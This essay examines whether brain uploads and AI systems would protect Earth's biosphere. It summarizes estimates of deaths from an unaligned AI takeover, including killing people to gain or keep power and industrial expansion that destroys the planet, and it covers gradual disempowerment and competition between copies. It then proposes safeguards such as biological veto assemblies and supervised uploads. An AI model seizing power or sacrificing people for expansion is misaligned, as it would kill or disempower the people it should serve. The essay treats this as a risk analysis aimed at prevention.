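In the summer of 1858, the stench of sewage in the Thames reached the Houses of Parliament, and members took 18 days to pass a law that funded new sewers. The two previous cholera outbreaks had killed more than 20,000 Londoners without prompting such a quick response. Powerful people tend to act fastest on dangers they can't escape, and nobody can yet escape the loss of breathable air or farming for long, since even a president's bunker would eventually run out of food.

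This protection is patchy. Rich people can buy air conditioning, move away from floods and profit from pollution that harms somebody else, and no politician's survival depends on tigers. But shared dependence gives almost everyone with power a selfish reason to prevent the worst losses, so Tom doesn't have to rely on their kindness.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) write in *Uploading Brain into Computer* that protecting the physical environment "may lose its purpose" as uploading spreads from the wealthy to the masses, although uploading may not be available to everyone. If the rich upload first, the people best able to protect the environment will for a time need it less than everyone else.

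### What it would cost to keep the Earth

Digital guardians could destroy the biosphere without meaning to. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose energy use doubled every year and the new energy came from nuclear plants. Waste heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in about six years, with a warming effect similar to that of today's extra greenhouse gases. After ten years it would reach 17%, which would eventually make most of the planet too hot for people. Computers could tolerate much more heat. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes cities of uploads where cooling water may leave the hardware close to boiling.

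The most useful estimate of what it would take to avoid this comes from Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asks how many people would die if unaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. He explicitly excludes futures in which emulated minds hold an appreciable share of that power. His estimate probably applies to uploads too, since sparing the Earth should take about as much whoever is building the factories, but this is an inference that Greenblatt doesn't make.

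Greenblatt compares the resources an AI would need for three ways of sparing people. Preserving the Earth would take the most, though he thinks it would probably take less than one billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. Keeping people's bodies alive in shelters while industry destroys the biosphere would take less. Keeping people only as uploads would take the least, perhaps one trillionth.

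These fractions are so small because sparing humans would mainly delay the AI. An AI with the whole planet's industry could expand into space and use the resources of other stars and galaxies for billions of years. If it started a little later, it would lose only the small part that had moved out of reach. Greenblatt thinks the AI could grow at full speed until it was able to build shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. This would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving the Earth intact and growing mostly in space would probably delay it by less than a year, and he is fairly confident that the delay would be less than three years. Uploading people would also take resources, since the AI would have to find and scan them all before they died. In the comments on the essay, Greenblatt estimated that keeping bodies alive would take between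 one and a thousand times the resources that uploads would.

One reader objected that a tiny fraction of everything is still a lot of galaxies. This matters for an AI that values only the total amount it can build, because it would always prefer another galaxy to the Earth. It matters less for anyone willing to give up a fixed fraction of their wealth, since one billionth of a million dollars is a tenth of a cent.

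The ranking is bad for the biosphere even if the guardians are fairly kind. A guardian who cared only slightly about Tom might save his life but still boil the oceans. If it thought Tom would survive as an upload, it might not even build him a shelter.

### How many people would die?

Greenblatt guesses that if AI took over, about half of all living people would die on average, and there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared a little or because others, such as aliens it met later, would reward it. But he thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. After adjusting for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at 15%, and the expected share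 of people it kills at 30%.

The takeover itself adds about a 5% chance of extinction, because killing people might help the AI win or keep power. Another 4% comes from AIs that want people dead or changed beyond recognition.

Several critics expected more deaths. One reader put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Nate Soares, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, replied that any weak preferences about humans would probably be distorted, and that existing people would probably not be the best way to satisfy them. Another reader thought an AI might start a nuclear war to take over quickly, though Greenblatt doubted that such a war would kill even half of humanity. A fourth critic, who expected people to fight back once they saw the oceans heating up, estimated that about 89% would die.

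Most of this argument is about whether a machine would care about people, so the death estimates are of little use for predicting how uploads would act, since uploads would start out caring about their families. Greenblatt's reasons why slight caring might not be enough are more relevant, because they also keep people from doing easy things they care about. An AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, might be racing against others, or might never get around to such a minor task.

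The estimates also depend on what counts as death. Greenblatt counts uploading someone without consent as death, unless the person would be fine with it on reflection. A reader pointed out that an AI could manoeuvre people into a choice between death, a modest life in a shelter and a far richer life as an upload. Most would choose uploading, but the reader thought their consent would be ambiguous at best.

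A well-meaning Anna could put Tom in the same position. She felt fine after her own scan, so she might sincerely believe that Tom was refusing something wonderful. If she let the valley's farms fail and offered him a free scan, that might count as killing him under Greenblatt's definition, even if she thought she was rescuing him.

### Why a small delay can still be too expensive

A delay that costs a sole ruler almost nothing could ruin a competitor. Suppose two groups of uploads start out equal and each doubles its industry every T months. If one of them loses d months protecting the biosphere and the other doesn't, the careful group ends up with a fraction

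2^(−d/T)

of its rival's industry. Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy was a doubling time of about a year. Hanson expects an economy of uploads to double in less than a month.

| Doubling time | After a one-month delay | After a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 94% | 50% |
| One month | 50% | 0.02% |

A year's delay might be enough to preserve the Earth, but if each group doubles in size every month, the one that waits would end up 4,096 times smaller than its rival. Even guardians who loved the biosphere might decide that they couldn't accept that disadvantage, especially if the rival was an unaligned AI. Whether the groups can agree to slow down together therefore matters at least as much as how kind they are.

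Competition could also drive people off the land without a race into space. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. States that live on oil revenue tend to listen to their citizens less because they need them less. If machines did all the work, AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets might stop supplying things that only biological people buy. This could happen without any AI disobeying anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

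*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give people time to notice what they were losing. But Tom's problem requires only that his land become worth more to someone else than he can pay.

Digital guardians might be tempted to use farmland for solar power. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, and solar panels on that area could supply very roughly 15 kilowatts on average. If an upload needs 20,000 chips, that would power about a thousandth of one upload. If Carlsmith's much lower estimate is right and 15 chips are enough, the land that feeds one person could power one or two uploads instead. If emulation took fewer chips, it would be easier to rescue people who want to upload, but farmland would also be more tempting to people who had already uploaded.

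Hanson is less worried. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he expects uploads to stay in their cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". Uploads might treat humans, who can no longer earn wages, like today's retirees, "who we rarely kill or steal from". The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since uploads would eventually retire too and might not want to set a precedent for robbing pensioners. But today's retirees vote, have working children and live among the people who support them. Hanson's upload era may also last only a year or two, and he says he doesn't know what comes next.

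His scenario assumes that uploads arrive when other AI is less than halfway to human abilities. Given how capable AI is in 2026, it will probably pass that point before uploads arrive, and uploads may be unable to earn wages either. Anna and Tom would then both depend on AI systems respecting their property. Anna would have a better reason to defend Tom's rights, but less power to do it.

### Would uploads remain loyal to people like Tom?

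The case for trusting uploads is that they would begin as people. A good emulation of someone who loves forests would love forests too. Designers of other AI have to train such concerns into a machine and then check whether they succeeded, whereas an upload's friends would already know its character. People also value places they never use. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, economists working for Alaska surveyed Americans and estimated that households would together pay about $2.8 billion to prevent another such spill on one stretch of coast. That was roughly one part in 2,000 of a year's national output. Respondents did not have to pay the amounts they stated, so the true figure may be lower, but the estimate would have to be about 500,000 times too high for the true share to be a billionth.

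Those in charge could also choose the first uploads for their values. Feygin and colleagues would look for volunteers high in benevolence and in what psychologists call universalism, which includes concern for the welfare of all people and for nature. They would exclude people convicted of violent crimes and have the final candidates live with the research team for as long as funding allowed. Scientific American says fast-thinking uploads might handle dangers like global warming better than biological people do, but that the overall balance of risks is unclear.

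Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, thinks this trust is a dangerous mistake. Having human desires, as Stalin did, isn't the same as caring about other people's. Most people have some conscience, but societies still need locks and police, and people who gain absolute power have rarely used it well. Dearnaley thinks an AI fit to hold such power would need to have no selfish desires, a standard no human upload could meet. He considers uploading without aligned AI more dangerous than AI without uploading, because uploads who could upgrade themselves would compete until the most ruthless or the quickest took charge. Most of the other uploads would suffer along with the biological people.

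Dearnaley is convincing about unchecked power, but less so in comparing uploads with AI. An unaligned AI might not care about anyone, while even a fairly selfish upload probably cares about a sister or a favourite beach. The upload is safer in that Tom could appeal to something it cares about, but it may be more dangerous because people would be quicker to trust it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical world that has banned more advanced AI but lets companies develop brain emulations, because these don't count as more advanced on the official benchmarks. In this scenario, a small group warns that unaligned emulations could threaten humanity as humanity once threatened other hominids.

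Even a kind upload might not stay attached to the valley. Hanson's typical upload runs at a thousand times human speed, so Anna would experience 1,000 years between one harvest and the next. If she could work for a subjective century before becoming too set in her ways, her career would last about five weeks. Tom would barely seem to move, and she might love him as people love a photograph. By the following spring, successors who had never met him would be in charge of the valley.

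Hanson's values suggest how a thoughtful person might come to see the loss of people like Tom. In an Econlib exchange (2016), he rated possible futures from 0, the worst, to 10, the best. He gave a 2 to a future without AI in which humans eventually died out naturally, and a 5 to one that reached the age of uploads. If biological humans went extinct a year later, he lowered the score only to 4.9. Hanson stressed that he writes about uploads as an expert on facts, not values. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib that such an extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that Hanson would surely be horrified if robots wiped out everyone he knew. Caplan is probably right about Hanson, but the uploads in charge might not know any biological people.

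### Copies that don't mind dying

Copying could change the values common among uploads even if no individual upload changed its mind. Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that fast, cheap copying could make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again. Uploads who were willing to copy themselves often and work for very little would soon outnumber those who weren't. If uploads who spend money on forests can afford fewer copies of themselves, the willingness to spend on forests will become rarer.

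Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members are willing to be deleted for the good of the group. Such a group could save a worker at its most alert, run a copy for an hour, delete that copy and start another from the saved version. It could also test a training method on thousands of copies and keep only the best. A worker who objected to being deleted would struggle to compete.

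Shulman imagines a war between a nation of these superorganisms and a nation of ordinary individuals. Whoever strikes first will destroy the other side but lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. A first strike therefore gives each individual on the attacking side a 90% chance of death, but for the superorganisms it is no worse than an ordinary day's deletions, since they can rebuild the hardware and copy everyone back. Shulman doesn't discuss the biosphere, but his example easily applies to it. Leaders who thought this way might accept a war that ruined the planet, even though Tom has no copies from which he could be restored.

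Identical copies could also make reliable guardians, much like the stored minds that Forethought would restart for each important decision. If the saved Anna cares about the valley, every copy of her that guards it will too. But whoever controlled the saved copy would control all the guards.

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that the risk depends largely on computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time from thieves, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. They also tentatively thought that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while slow computers made its effects gradual. Computers have become much faster since then, but an upload that needs 20,000 chips would still spread slowly.

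People might need to trust uploads for only a short time. Anna Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, described emulation as a stage that is unstable but might help people build safe AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that the research could instead help someone build dangerous AI first, by revealing how the brain's algorithms work. If AGI arrives before uploads anyway, both the benefit and the danger are smaller.

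### Keeping some decision-makers biological

The simplest safeguard is to keep some powerful people dependent on the biosphere. A country could require its leaders to stay biological while in office, or to wait to upload until everyone else who wants to has done so. It could also give an assembly of biological humans a veto over anything that would change the air, oceans or farmland.

Such leaders would share Tom's reasons for protecting the valley, but also his weaknesses. An attacker could threaten them with a plague, which is what digital leaders were supposed to prevent. It would help to split the powers, so that digital defenders had authority to fight back after an attack while the biological assembly controlled land, energy and industry in peacetime. But to uploads running at a thousand times human speed, waiting a day for the assembly to vote would feel like waiting nearly three years.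 Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could keep their formal powers while machines made all the decisions that mattered, and a hurried assembly that relied on AI advice could easily end up this way.

Voting rules matter too. Dearnaley proposes one vote for each original biological person, shared by all of that person's copies, so Anna couldn't outvote the valley by copying herself a million times. Hanson instead considers weighting votes by speed. Under that rule, a million uploads running at a thousand times human speed would have a billion votes, more than the 820 million biological people who would remain if nine in ten uploaded. Dearnaley's rule is much better for Tom, but it wouldn't protect him from an ordinary majority, because uploads would still outnumber people like him nine to one.

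Dearnaley would also limit uploads' ability to copy, speed up and improve themselves. Governments could forbid most of these, or allow them only to uploads who gave up some mental privacy or accepted close supervision by an aligned AI. A reader suggested editing and monitoring an upload until it was trustworthy, while admitting that such experiments on a humanlike mind would be dystopian. Slower, supervised guardians would be safer for Tom but weaker against an unaligned AI without those limits. If people could build an AI trustworthy enough to supervise uploads, it could probably guard the biosphere without them.

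### Giving the Earth legal protection

Biological people who could be outvoted by digital minds would need rights that a majority couldn't easily remove. They could own the Earth's surface through a trust, or a constitution could forbid industry that made the planet less habitable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) leaves open whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations remained, so a law that protected "humanity" might allow uploads to let every biological person die. The law should instead name living bodies and the ecosystems they depend on. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* calls for planning what kinds of digital minds to create, as well as reforming norms and institutions. Such planning would let people insist on guardians who cared about the biosphere before many digital minds existed.

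A treaty has banned mining in Antarctica since 1998, which is some precedent for protecting a place where few people live. But mining there would be difficult and expensive, so there has never been much temptation to break the ban. Uploads would be more tempted to use a sunny, flat valley.

Shulman's identical copies could help to enforce such a law. There could be one inspector for every resident, each regularly reset to a saved state so that its loyalties didn't change. Rival states could send joint teams of copies that each side trusted, and allow them only short public messages so that they couldn't pass on secrets. This could stop a race in which each side ruined the Earth for fear that the other would. Shulman acknowledges that the same inspectors could enforce a permanent tyranny, so how well they protected the biosphere would depend on the law they were enforcing.

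### Moving heavy industry off the planet

If factories and power plants moved into space, uploads could keep growing without heating the Earth or covering its farmland. Commenters on Greenblatt's essay discussed starting with the Moon and then Mercury. At the doubling rates above, waste heat would become dangerous within about a decade, so lasting growth would have to move off the planet fairly soon anyway.

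Moving industry into space would be hardest in the first few years, because it would take mines, rockets and factories on Earth that could seriously damage the biosphere before anything replaced them. A state that moved early would also fall behind one that stayed, and the table above shows how quickly a year's delay could matter. The move would therefore need an agreement that bound everyone, including AI systems that did not need the biosphere.

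Biological people would have the best chance of getting such an agreement, or any of the other safeguards, before powerful people upload themselves. Until then, a president who signs it is protecting air that both the president and Tom breathe. After uploading, the president would no longer need that air, and Tom would be asking for a favour.
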